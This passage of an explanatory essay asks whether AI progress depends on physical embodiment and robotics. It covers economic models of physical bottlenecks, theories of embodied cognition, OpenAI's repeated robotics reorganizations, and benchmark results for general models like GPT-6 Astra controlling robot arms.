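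If McGrew is right, companies can't wait until after superintelligence to deal with the physical world, because they can't reach superintelligence without it. His work at Arda complicates this a little, because it suggests that better AI may remove much of the delay in a controlled factory. He thinks existing industrial arms are precise enough for 90% of factory tasks but lack the software. An engineer at the defense company Anduril used Arda's system, in which general-purpose models direct specialized tools, to simulate the assembly of an actuator in 90 minutes instead of several days.

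AI researchers disagree about how much the physical world will matter. In September 2026, Patel (2026) brought three of them together for the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, they were asked what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra answered that AI might excel on every benchmark and still face a gap between simulation and reality. The other two named limits of the models themselves, such as poor judgment and the need for a new kind of architecture.

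### Weak links in the economy

Economists have modeled the same problem for the whole economy. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can compensate for a shortage of the other, whereas if σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits total output.

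Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers work that people or machines can do virtually. The physical sector covers the rest, including surgery and classroom teaching. If *P* and *I* are what the two sectors produce, total output is

*Y* = [τ*P*^ρ + (1 − τ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where τ is the weight of the physical sector and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6, which makes ρ negative. As *I* grows without limit, the second term then shrinks to zero and output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) × *P*. They call this intelligence saturation. Suppose, for illustration, that the sectors start out equal and have equal weight. Ten times as much intelligence then raises output 2.1 times, a hundred times as much raises it 2.6 times, and an infinite amount raises it only 2.8 times. With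 σ above 1 there would be no ceiling, but Kording considers that unrealistic at present. "We kind of need actual stuff," he told Penn Today.

The theory is sound, but the value of σ is uncertain. Nobody has measured it for intelligence and physical work, so Kording and Marinescu borrowed an estimate for capital and labor in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labor more like intelligence. The match is rough because factory workers supply physical work as well as intelligence.

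The ceiling also depends on *P* staying fixed, but on the cognition-first view, AI would quickly build more and better machines. Kording and Marinescu expect machines to improve much more slowly than AI. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. The price of having AI do a given task, by contrast, has been halving about every six months. The robot trend, like Brooks's rule, comes from a period when people did the engineering.

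Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide the economy into many essential tasks and call the scarce ones weak links. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most estimates for capital and labor lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks should be no higher. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income that businesses pay for it has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if cheap computing can't replace everything else.

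If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, their model would multiply GDP by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, and the gain is only about 18%. But the result depends heavily on σ. The gain is 50% at σ = 0.5, GDP more than triples at 0.75, and the gain becomes infinite at 1. The calculation also assumes that infinitely good thinking never leads to the automation of any physical task, which the cognition-first view denies.

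The full model drops that assumption. Automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner.

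These models support the claim that slow tasks can hold back an economy with highly capable machines, but they give less reason to think that those tasks will be physical. Jones and Tonetti use Moravec's paradox to justify their assumption that machines first take over the tasks at which people are least productive, but their examples of work that people may keep for decades include negotiating a delicate business deal as well as rewiring a building. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an entirely cognitive example, in which computers can invert a matrix very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

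## The case that intelligence itself needs a body

The cognition-first and separate-bottleneck views share the assumption that an AI without a body can become extremely intelligent, but differ on how much that would help with physical work. People who hold the embodied-intelligence view reject this assumption. If they are right, a company that postpones work on robots will eventually stop making progress on its models' intelligence too.

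In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested two ways to begin building machines that might compete with people intellectually. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. He thought researchers should try both. Most early AI researchers took the abstract route and wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. The embodied-intelligence view grew out of dissatisfaction with the results.

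### Skill, insects and the fly's eye

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked rule-based AI in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* and in later work on skill. He argued that beginners follow rules but experts mostly don't. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear when the situation calls for it, without consulting a rule about engine speed. Dreyfus thought that people can tell what matters in a situation partly because they have bodies, with needs and practiced habits, and that no list of rules could replace this. Much of his criticism doesn't apply to today's neural networks, because they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, but his point about bodies still does.

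Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, came to a similar view by building robots. His robots ran several simple processes in parallel, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. They worked unsupervised in ordinary offices without a central model of the world. A robot doesn't need a stored map of the chairs if it can see where they are. Brooks called this using "the world as its own model".

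Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard went further in their 2006 book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, arguing that a body's shape and materials do part of the work one might attribute to a brain. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) give examples in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*. Certain machines can walk with no sensors, controller or motors, because physics alone produces the gait. In a house fly's eye, the facets are packed more densely toward the front. When the fly moves straight ahead, objects to the side sweep across its view faster than objects in front. The uneven spacing compensates for this, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit works across the whole eye.

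These examples show that a good body can make control and perception easier. However, they concern walking and steering, and theories of embodied cognition, as *Learning body models* (2022) notes, also gave the body an essential role in high-level abstract thinking. That stronger view can mean several things:

- **The meaning claim:** without a body, a system's words and symbols don't refer to anything.
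- **The causation claim:** a system has to act on the world to learn what causes what.
- **The efficiency claim:** a system without a body can learn the same things, but needs far more data.

### Meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would find only more words, never the things they refer to. A program that only manipulates symbols seems to be in the same position. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must be connected to things through the senses.

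*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) applies a similar argument to language models. A sentence is one person's interpretation of a scene and leaves most of the scene out. Some explanations also depend on experience the speaker may not have. A model asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat can explain what the color means, but that explanation ultimately rests on people having safely eaten bananas of that color.

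That is true, but people rely on the same kind of evidence. Almost everyone who knows that death cap mushrooms are deadly learned it from other people. Harnad's theory allows for this, since someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can recognize a zebra from the description "a striped horse". He also proposed that neural networks might link symbols to things by learning to recognize objects from sensory input. This kind of grounding requires something like a camera, but it's much less clear that it requires hands. General-purpose models already train on images as well as text.

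Hoffmann and Patni accept that language models have much better grounding than the old symbolic programs. They object that a model can hold a conversation about cycling or skiing without being able to do either. But so can a person who has only read about skiing. That person lacks a skill, but we wouldn't normally say they don't know what "skiing" means.

### Cause and effect

*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) argues that language models learn which things tend to occur together, whereas an agent that acts on its surroundings can learn what causes what.

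Statisticians have a notation for the difference between observing something and intervening on it. When a barometer's needle falls, a storm often follows, so *P*(storm | needle low) is high. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring a storm, so *P*(storm | do(needle low)), the probability of a storm after someone forces the needle down, is no higher than usual. Someone who had only watched barometers might not know this, but could find out by moving the needle.

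Paolo and colleagues add that language models make things up because they do not "care" about the truth. In their view, an agent that had to keep itself in existence would learn to value true beliefs, because false ones would be dangerous.

However, people publish the results of their experiments, so a model can get causal information by reading about what happened when somebody moved the needle. An agent can also run its own experiments without a physical body. An AI coding agent does this when it changes one line of a program and runs it again. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which researchers could study complete agents more cheaply than with robots.

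Paolo and colleagues don't really disagree, because they define embodiment broadly. Their definition covers anything that perceives its environment, acts on it, learns from it and adapts, including an intelligent router in a telecommunications network. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because these systems have a goal and learn from what users do. (This example fits poorly with the argument about truth, since a system that learns from clicks can do very well by promoting falsehoods.) A coding agent that kept learning from its own work would also count as embodied. The causation claim may therefore be correct without being a reason to build robots.

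### Learning from less data

The efficiency claim is the most modest of the three and the easiest to defend. Suppose a robot must learn the force at which a paper cup crumples, to within a thousandth of the range of forces it can apply. If it can choose how hard to squeeze each cup, it can start at the middle of the range and halve the remaining range with each squeeze. Ten cups are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it can only watch somebody squeeze cups at random strengths, it will need on the order of a thousand, since few squeezes will fall close to the critical force.

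The saving comes from choosing what to try next, which a program can also do in software or in a simulation. Robots have a further advantage, as Paolo and colleagues point out, because their sensors automatically record matching sights, sounds and other signals. Engineers who train a model on a fixed dataset have to collect and match these themselves.

Inefficient learning is a serious problem only where data is scarce, as it is for movement and touch but not for text. The efficiency claim therefore predicts difficulty with about the same skills as the separate-bottleneck view does, and it doesn't imply that reasoning will stall.

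### The kitten carousel

Supporters of the view often cite an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes how they raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk. The other could not, but the carousel moved it along with the first, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", where a sheet of glass covers a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

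One possible explanation was that riding had made the kittens reluctant to move at all. Held's group tested this by letting kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they rode. The same kitten then passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

Other researchers had difficulty replicating the original result. One team suspected that the riding kittens had paid less attention. It gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. The more attentive kittens learned to judge depth, although they had not walked. Bermejo and colleagues point out that these kittens were not entirely passive, since they could move their heads or control the cart. They distinguish between movement that helps an animal learn to perceive, movement that is necessary for that learning, and movement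 that is part of the learning itself. The attention study is evidence for the first and weakest of these roles. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another possibility, that the riding kittens saw well but had not yet learned which movements should go with what they saw.

Paolo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that embodied interaction is vital in shaping cognitive abilities. That goes too far, because the tests measured how kittens used sight to guide their movements, not how they reasoned. Machines also don't have to learn as cats do, since image-recognition networks learned to identify objects from still photographs.

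The experiment has more to do with how engineers train robots. Hoffmann and Patni compare the riding kitten to a teleoperated robot. The robot has one advantage, since the recording can include the motor commands, which the kitten never received. But somebody else still chooses every action, so the robot never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Robots that hardly use their bodies

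Adding a robot to a language model wouldn't satisfy Pfeifer and Bongard either. Hoffmann and Patni call most AI-powered robots, including SayCan and RT-2, "weakly embodied". The model typically controls only the gripper, sending commands three to ten times a second, and gets no information about the arm's joints or contact forces. The robots tend to be simple arms with two-fingered grippers, and their shape and materials contribute little.

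This simplification lets one model control very different robots, but Hoffmann and Patni think it creates a dilemma. If the model represents each body in detail, data from one robot becomes less useful for another, and if it leaves the details out, it can't exploit them. They suggest that each robot should learn by acting in its own body, and that engineers should ideally design the body and the controller together.

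This may be good advice for making robots more agile, but it is a weak argument for the claim that intelligence needs a body. The success of weakly embodied robots is some evidence against that claim. RT-2, for example, had almost no information about its own arm, yet it could identify which bag was about to fall off a table.

### Proofs from models without bodies

If abstract reasoning required a body, language models should have struggled with advanced mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians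 used several proof checkers the next day to confirm that the steps were valid.

However, a person with a body helped. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to a more promising one, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, is a clearer example. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in December 2026 that an internal Anthropic model had settled it by finding a counterexample, in a five-page proof.

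If the model produced the proof without understanding it, as someone could argue, then understanding in that sense isn't needed to settle famous open problems, and the lack of it would not be a bottleneck for AI research.

Tan and Jaiswal argued in 2023 that most discerning researchers would not be convinced that an AI had general intelligence until it had successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled, real surroundings for a long time. Proofs would not meet this standard, which is reasonable for an AI that is supposed to do everything a person can do. But the standard makes a body necessary by definition, and a model could fail to meet it simply because nobody had built a good enough robot.

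### Second-hand experience

Defenders of the embodied-intelligence view answer that these models depend on human bodies indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text and recorded the video on which the models train. Hoffmann and Patni describe the resulting knowledge as largely disembodied, or else indirectly and shallowly embodied in a human-like form. Even mathematical language is full of words from physical life. Sequences "approach" limits, and an operator "maps" a "space" into itself.

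This may well be right about where the models' abilities came from. It is hard to test, since almost everything a language model reads has a human source. There are exceptions in narrow domains, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. But this answer no longer supports the prediction that matters most here, that an AI needs a body to be intelligent. If a model can inherit the benefits of a body from billions of people who have one, it needs its own only to learn things that people have not recorded.

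Some prominent critics of language models think text is not enough but do not conclude that AI needs a body. They want AI to have a world model, an internal model of its surroundings that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of possible actions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed an AI design based on world models in 2022. Tan and Jaiswal observe that he says little or nothing in his work on world models about a body being necessary for human-level AI. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, argued in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds* that language models lack grounding in physical reality and that AI needs models of three-dimensional space. A system could learn much of what LeCun and Li describe by watching, without a body.

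### Where the models still go wrong

The best recent evidence for the embodied-intelligence view comes from models' mistakes on simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

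People did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the models' order was the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64.

Longer reasoning helped little on visual questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model would get every variant right on four tries each. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and procedural families, but only from 67% to 70% on visual families.

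The share of visual errors in everyday use could be quite different from 73%, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 58% of the questions include an image. Still, *StateSight* (2026), a separate test of whether models can reconstruct spatial arrangements from images, also found that misperceiving the image was the most common type of error.

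Having a body might explain why people do better. The people in Kelly and colleagues' study saw the same still images as the models and couldn't walk around the mugs, but they had spent their lives moving among objects and picking them up. If that experience were essential, models without it should have improved slowly. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62% on the visual families, up from 31% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%, up from 74% for GPT-6 Astra. These are general-purpose models without bodies, although people dispute what OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on.

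Touch would be a tougher test of second-hand experience, partly because few people record it. As Hoffmann and Patni note, tactile data also depends heavily on the hand and sensor that recorded it, and a hand identifies an object by moving over it, so the data can't be separated from the movements that produced it.

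## How AI laboratories have ordered language, reasoning and robotics

AI companies have to decide where to put their staff and money before this argument is settled. OpenAI has disbanded a robotics team twice in ten years, though the second time the work continued in other groups. Google DeepMind has developed robot models alongside its general models, and several younger companies have worked on robots from the beginning.

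### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI worked on robots before it worked seriously on language. The journalist 宋 (2026) reports in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that a 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework. McGrew, who worked on the early robots, says in the interview *How to build the AGI future* that the team hoped sufficiently complicated training environments would teach the AI to generalize beyond its narrow task. OpenAI then saw robotics as a possible route to general intelligence, which is close to the embodied-intelligence view, although most of the training used a simulated body.

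In 2018 the team trained a system called Dactyl to turn a block to a requested orientation with a human-shaped robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) used the same type of hand on a much harder object. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn. The difficult part was tracking the cube and moving the fingers without dropping it. One neural network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and another selected finger movements 12.5 times a second.

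The team trained both networks entirely in simulation, which avoided wear on the fragile robot hand. Redesigned parts also made its finger tendons last five to ten times longer. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the team used a huge number of slightly different simulated worlds, varying properties such as friction and mass. An algorithm widened the variation as the policy improved. Since no fixed set of movements would work in all these worlds, the policy had to infer how each one behaved. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it also did this on the real hand, using its short-term memory to adjust as it went.

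After the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice, the best system solved the cube about 20% to 60% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. It could keep going with a glove on the hand or some of the fingers tied together. This was impressive for 2019, but it took a lot of practice to teach a machine one skill.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI ended its robotics work in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the robotics team, made this public on a podcast the following July. VentureBeat reported that he blamed a shortage of data. He had expected reinforcement learning and robot-generated data to achieve a great deal, but by 2021 he believed that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, added "IQ points" a hundred times more efficiently. Text for pretraining was plentiful, and OpenAI had released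 its language model GPT-3 a few months before it closed the robotics team.

Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company. But its mission was artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he had concluded that robots were a poor way to get there. His claim is narrower than the cognition-first view because it doesn't include the prediction that language models would later solve robotics. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that he thought the work might resume once video models were powerful enough, though these needed far more computing power than text models.

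Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Bill Gates a similar account in January 2024. In the conversation, quoted in MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*, he said, "We started robots too early," and added that the company had always planned to return to them.

Money probably mattered too. VentureBeat noted that robotics requires a lot of capital and had ruined or exhausted several companies. Microsoft had meanwhile invested $1 billion in OpenAI and was putting GPT-3 into its own products.

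### The return to robots

OpenAI first returned to robotics as an investor, leading a funding round for 1X, a Norwegian robot maker, in March 2023. In February 2024 it invested in Figure and agreed to develop AI models for the company's humanoids. Figure ended the agreement a year later. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot company can't outsource its AI any more than its hardware, according to a TechCrunch report reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Figure drops OpenAI in favor of in-house models*. 宋 sees a practical problem behind this, which is that a robot's failures happen at the hardware company while the people who could learn from them work elsewhere.

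By then OpenAI, which had left robotics in 2020 because robot data was scarce, had rebuilt its own robotics team. In February 2025 it began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco to record this data. ifeng's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) describes about 100 people working there in three shifts, controlling robot arms remotely. They began with tasks such as putting rubber ducks into cups and moved on to folding clothes and loading toasters.

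On May 31, 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI Robotics was hiring. He wanted robots that would help skilled workers build infrastructure, and eventually a personal robot for everyone. The number of advertised robotics jobs rose from 11 in May to 27 in September, and some offered a base salary of up to $500,000.

### The team disbands again

The team lasted another 166 days. On November 13, 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into the main research group under Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and its applied robotics and hardware teams into a larger product organization under Greg Brockman, its president. A spokesperson said the aim was to speed up work on robots. OpenAI is still developing a humanoid, which Altman wants to demonstrate in 2027. An OpenAI engineer replied to the news by pointing to 15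 open robotics jobs, though *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) notes that the company was advertising more than 800 jobs in all.

OpenAI told Shao that in January its researchers had assumed the best way to build capable robots was to start from Sora, its video generator, which needs some implicit knowledge of how objects move in order to make realistic videos. The plan changed during the year, when general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, turned out to be able to control robots directly. A month before the reorganization, Nvidia researchers had reported that Astra beat the best specialized model on a simulated benchmark, by 74.8% to 51%. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, read the reorganization as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem" and sees it as one more application of a general model, like legal work or coding.

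OpenAI was also under financial pressure. It had reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Altman had already told staff to give up "side quests", and Sora was among the projects the company dropped. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from Astra's abilities and how much from the need to cut costs.

*OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes an objection from Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, that robotics companies working on factory floors gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets can't reproduce. A general model may be able to identify a metal bracket, but it has no data from handling the brackets in a particular plant, where they may arrive oily or tangled.

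Tedrake is probably right that such data matters, but robots may not need much of it. ifeng reports results for GR00T 2, a robot model that Nvidia released in November 2026. It succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks that it had not been trained to do on the robot being tested. Five demonstrations of each task, less than three minutes of recording, raised this to 95%. If other models adapt as quickly, a company's presence in factories gives it only a small head start on routine work. The advantage would be larger for rare failures, because recording those takes longer.

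Other objections concern speed and reliability. Kommersant's *OpenAI распустила команду робототехники и сделала ставку на GPT* (2026) points out that general models are slow and need a constant internet connection when they run in the cloud, whereas small specialized models can run on the robot's own computer. Robotics workers who spoke to 宋 agreed that general models help but said they were still far from replacing specialized ones.

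### Google DeepMind's parallel course

Google continued its robotics research after OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2020. Google researchers built SayCan and RT-2 while others at the company worked on language models, and in 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics, a version of its general Gemini model for robots.

Its latest system divides the work between two models. One follows the production process and estimates how far the task has progressed. The other, Gemini Robotics 2.5, was trained on robot movements and controls the arms and hands. On November 10, 2026, the company showed them running Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, in Mercedes factories in Germany and Hungary. The robot took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with a success rate of 96%. A general model, Gemini 4 Argon, helped build simulations and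 analyze failures.

DeepMind is betting that general intelligence and robot data are complements, as the separate-bottleneck view would predict. It continually pays for robot data, but its robots can also benefit from each new version of Gemini. The factory result is good but limited to one task, and ifeng notes that Google has not published long-run failure rates or production costs. At a 96% success rate, a robot that moves one part a minute would make two or three mistakes an hour.

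### Companies that put robots first

Physical Intelligence, Skild and Generalist are American startups that want to build general-purpose AI for controlling robots. They agree with OpenAI that better intelligence matters more than better hardware, but they expect to get that intelligence mainly by training on robots' own experience.

In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence describe a single model for many tasks, which keeps improving through reinforcement learning after its robots are deployed. Skild is building one model for many kinds of robot. Generalist's co-founder Pete Florence told the investor Lonsdale that robots learn through data and experience, as people do. The two also discussed data as an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

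Astra has made that advantage look less secure. According to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), investors had valued robotics companies on the assumption that general models would struggle to take over their field, and now ask whether a company's product might be replaceable. Funding for Chinese robotics companies fell in September, the month OpenAI released Astra. Astra was at most part of the cause, because regulators had also become stricter about stock market listings for humanoid makers, and sales had lagged behind the companies' valuations.

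Researchers are also divided. In a survey of more than 100 of them at IROS, a large robotics conference, about a third thought the new models meant robotics research was over, while the largest group saw large models as a tool.

Specialized models still have the advantage of being small. In early December 2026, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reported, Multiverse Computing shrank one of Physical Intelligence's models by 60%, so it runs on a cheap onboard computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

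Tesla and Figure chose to design the robot and its AI together. Tesla announced its Optimus humanoid in 2021 and showed a prototype in 2022. Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to the robot. 韩工观察 (2026), in *具身智能，卡在哪*, a commentary on the Chinese site TMTPost, cites company results showing that the robot succeeded in about 56% of 420 attempts, with success rates of 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying a living room.

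Few humanoids of any make are doing ordinary jobs yet. The same commentary cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that makers shipped almost 25,000 in the first half of 2026. About 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government centers that collect robot data.

Unitree, a Chinese company known for its agile robots, prioritized hardware. It also trains robot models, including one trained on about 2,500 hours of real-robot data, but it can sell robots that run on other developers' models.

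### Two forecasts from inside robotics

Eric Jang, who left Google's robotics group in 2022 to lead AI at 1X, argued in 2024 that general intelligence would arrive in software and in robots at roughly the same time. A program that only moves data around gets predictable results, whereas a robot can't reliably tell whether it has flipped a light switch. Jang expected AI agents to face the same uncertainty once they began dealing with customers or ordering cars. Like robots, they would then need ways to tell when they are likely to fail, foresee the consequences of an action, and learn from their own experience. He reasoned that if the engineering problems are the same, the solutions should arrive together. He also considered robot hardware ready.

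So far Jang's timing looks wrong. AI systems were proving famous conjectures in late 2026, while Figure's robot failed to tidy most living rooms. Two fields can share engineering problems and still progress at different speeds if one has far more data. Another of Jang's arguments in the same essay was more accurate. He thought a company should prepare its largest model for every possible use, because it can afford to train only one such model at a time. OpenAI now seems to be treating robotics as one of those uses.

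Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, publicly revised his opinion at an industrial fair in Shanghai on October 12, 2026. He said that Unitree had connected GPT-6 to its robots and that they had done better than he expected. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade or more was not believing in AI enough. He added that GPT-7 might solve embodied AI in 2027, so the breakthrough could come within one or two years. Ten days later he showed a Unitree robot copying a painting, changing colors and rinsing its brush, without special training for the task.

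This is a notable admission from a robot maker, but a company that sells robot bodies also gains if another company supplies a cheap AI model to control them. Wang's date for the breakthrough has not moved any closer, since 韩工观察 records that he was already talking about "next year or the year after" in November 2025. The difference is that he now expects the breakthrough to come from a general model. In November 2026 he also said that robots still tend to fail in the last few millimeters of jobs such as plugging parts together.

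### How much this history can show

OpenAI put language first and now has a model that can control robots, so its order of work appears to have succeeded, although its leaders did not foresee how. Zaremba had expected video models to reopen the field, and OpenAI researchers still expected that in January 2026. The company launched Astra as a model for coding, computer use and 3D modeling, as Williams describes. Its skill with robots attracted attention only the following week, when an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

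Astra also arrived before anyone had fully automated AI research. Its success is evidence that a better general model can help robots, but we can learn little from it about whether many automated researchers would solve the rest of robotics. The assumption that they would is the weakest premise of the cognition-first view.

The order may have depended as much on what a company could afford as on what it believed. 韩工观察 cites estimates that the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data on real physical interaction, that a general robot model needs at least 10 million, and that an hour of remote-controlled recording costs 500 to 1,000 yuan. Recording the missing hours would then cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, though nobody knows whether 10 million hours is the right target. That sum would have used up most or all of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, but it was a small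 fraction of what OpenAI lost in three months of 2026.

OpenAI may also have benefited from robotics work that other laboratories continued after it stopped. After 2020 they kept recording demonstrations, building simulators and publishing papers and code, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably learned from some of this. Astra may also have learned from OpenAI's own robot recordings, though it is unclear whether the company used them. If every laboratory had left robotics in 2020, Astra might have been a worse robot controller, and Nvidia would have had fewer specialized models to compare it with.

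Other AI companies have shown interest in robotics. ByteDance has been advertising dozens of robotics jobs. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the Financial Times reported in early December 2026 that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies known for their language models, were moving into AI for robots.

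## Whether general AI models can control robots directly

OpenAI now expects its general models to become good robot controllers as they improve. The cognition-first view depends on something close to this. If physical skill comes with general capability, automating AI research would improve robots even with nobody working on them. Otherwise, somebody would still have to solve robotics separately.

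Until the autumn of 2026, general models were poor at controlling robots directly. When Anthropic tested such models in July, they completed at most 5.5% of the tasks on a simulated benchmark (Zhang, Wang et al., *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, did much better.

### How Astra moves an arm

Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark in which a robot with two arms attempts 42 tasks at a table. Each trial ran as a loop:

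1. The software sends the model three color images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the current position, rotation and opening of both grippers. The model gets no depth measurements and no object coordinates, so it has to judge distances from the pictures.
2. The model reasons about the scene and requests a target. It can set up to 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for how far the fingers open. To lower the right hand by five centimeters, it changes only that hand's height.
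3. Conventional software checks the target, uses inverse kinematics to convert it into joint angles, and sends commands to the joints 25 times a second. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. After the movement, the software sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from the target. The model then chooses its next target.

The loop can repeat up to 100 times. Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made functions such as "pick up", which would have done part of the task for the model, and put no trained robot model between Astra and the arm. Astra gets no feedback while the arm is moving, so it can detect a collision only afterwards.

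Some testers also let the model write programs as it works. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin et al., 2026) ran Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and connected it to real robot arms with a depth-sensing camera on the wrist. Astra could write a short program to calculate a block's position from the depth image, send the arm there, and rewrite the program if the grasp failed. The programs let the model measure distances instead of guessing them, but this is still agent-as-policy because the model decides what to do after each result.

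### Good judgment, poor precision

Astra succeeded in 472 of its 2,100 RoboDojo trials, or 22.5%. That put it ahead of all 40 specialized policies on the public leaderboard on September 10, the best of which, DM0.5, managed 19.3%. Astra's lead was brief, as Williams noted on October 1, and it hid large differences between types of task:

| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
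| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did well when the hard part was working out what to do. It succeeded 60% of the time when told to arrange digits into the largest possible number, while no specialized policy reached 5%. But in a mahjong task, it failed all 50 trials even though it could identify the tile that matched its opponent's play. The best specialized policy succeeded 90% of the time. Astra built a tower in 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best specialized policy. In one failure, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

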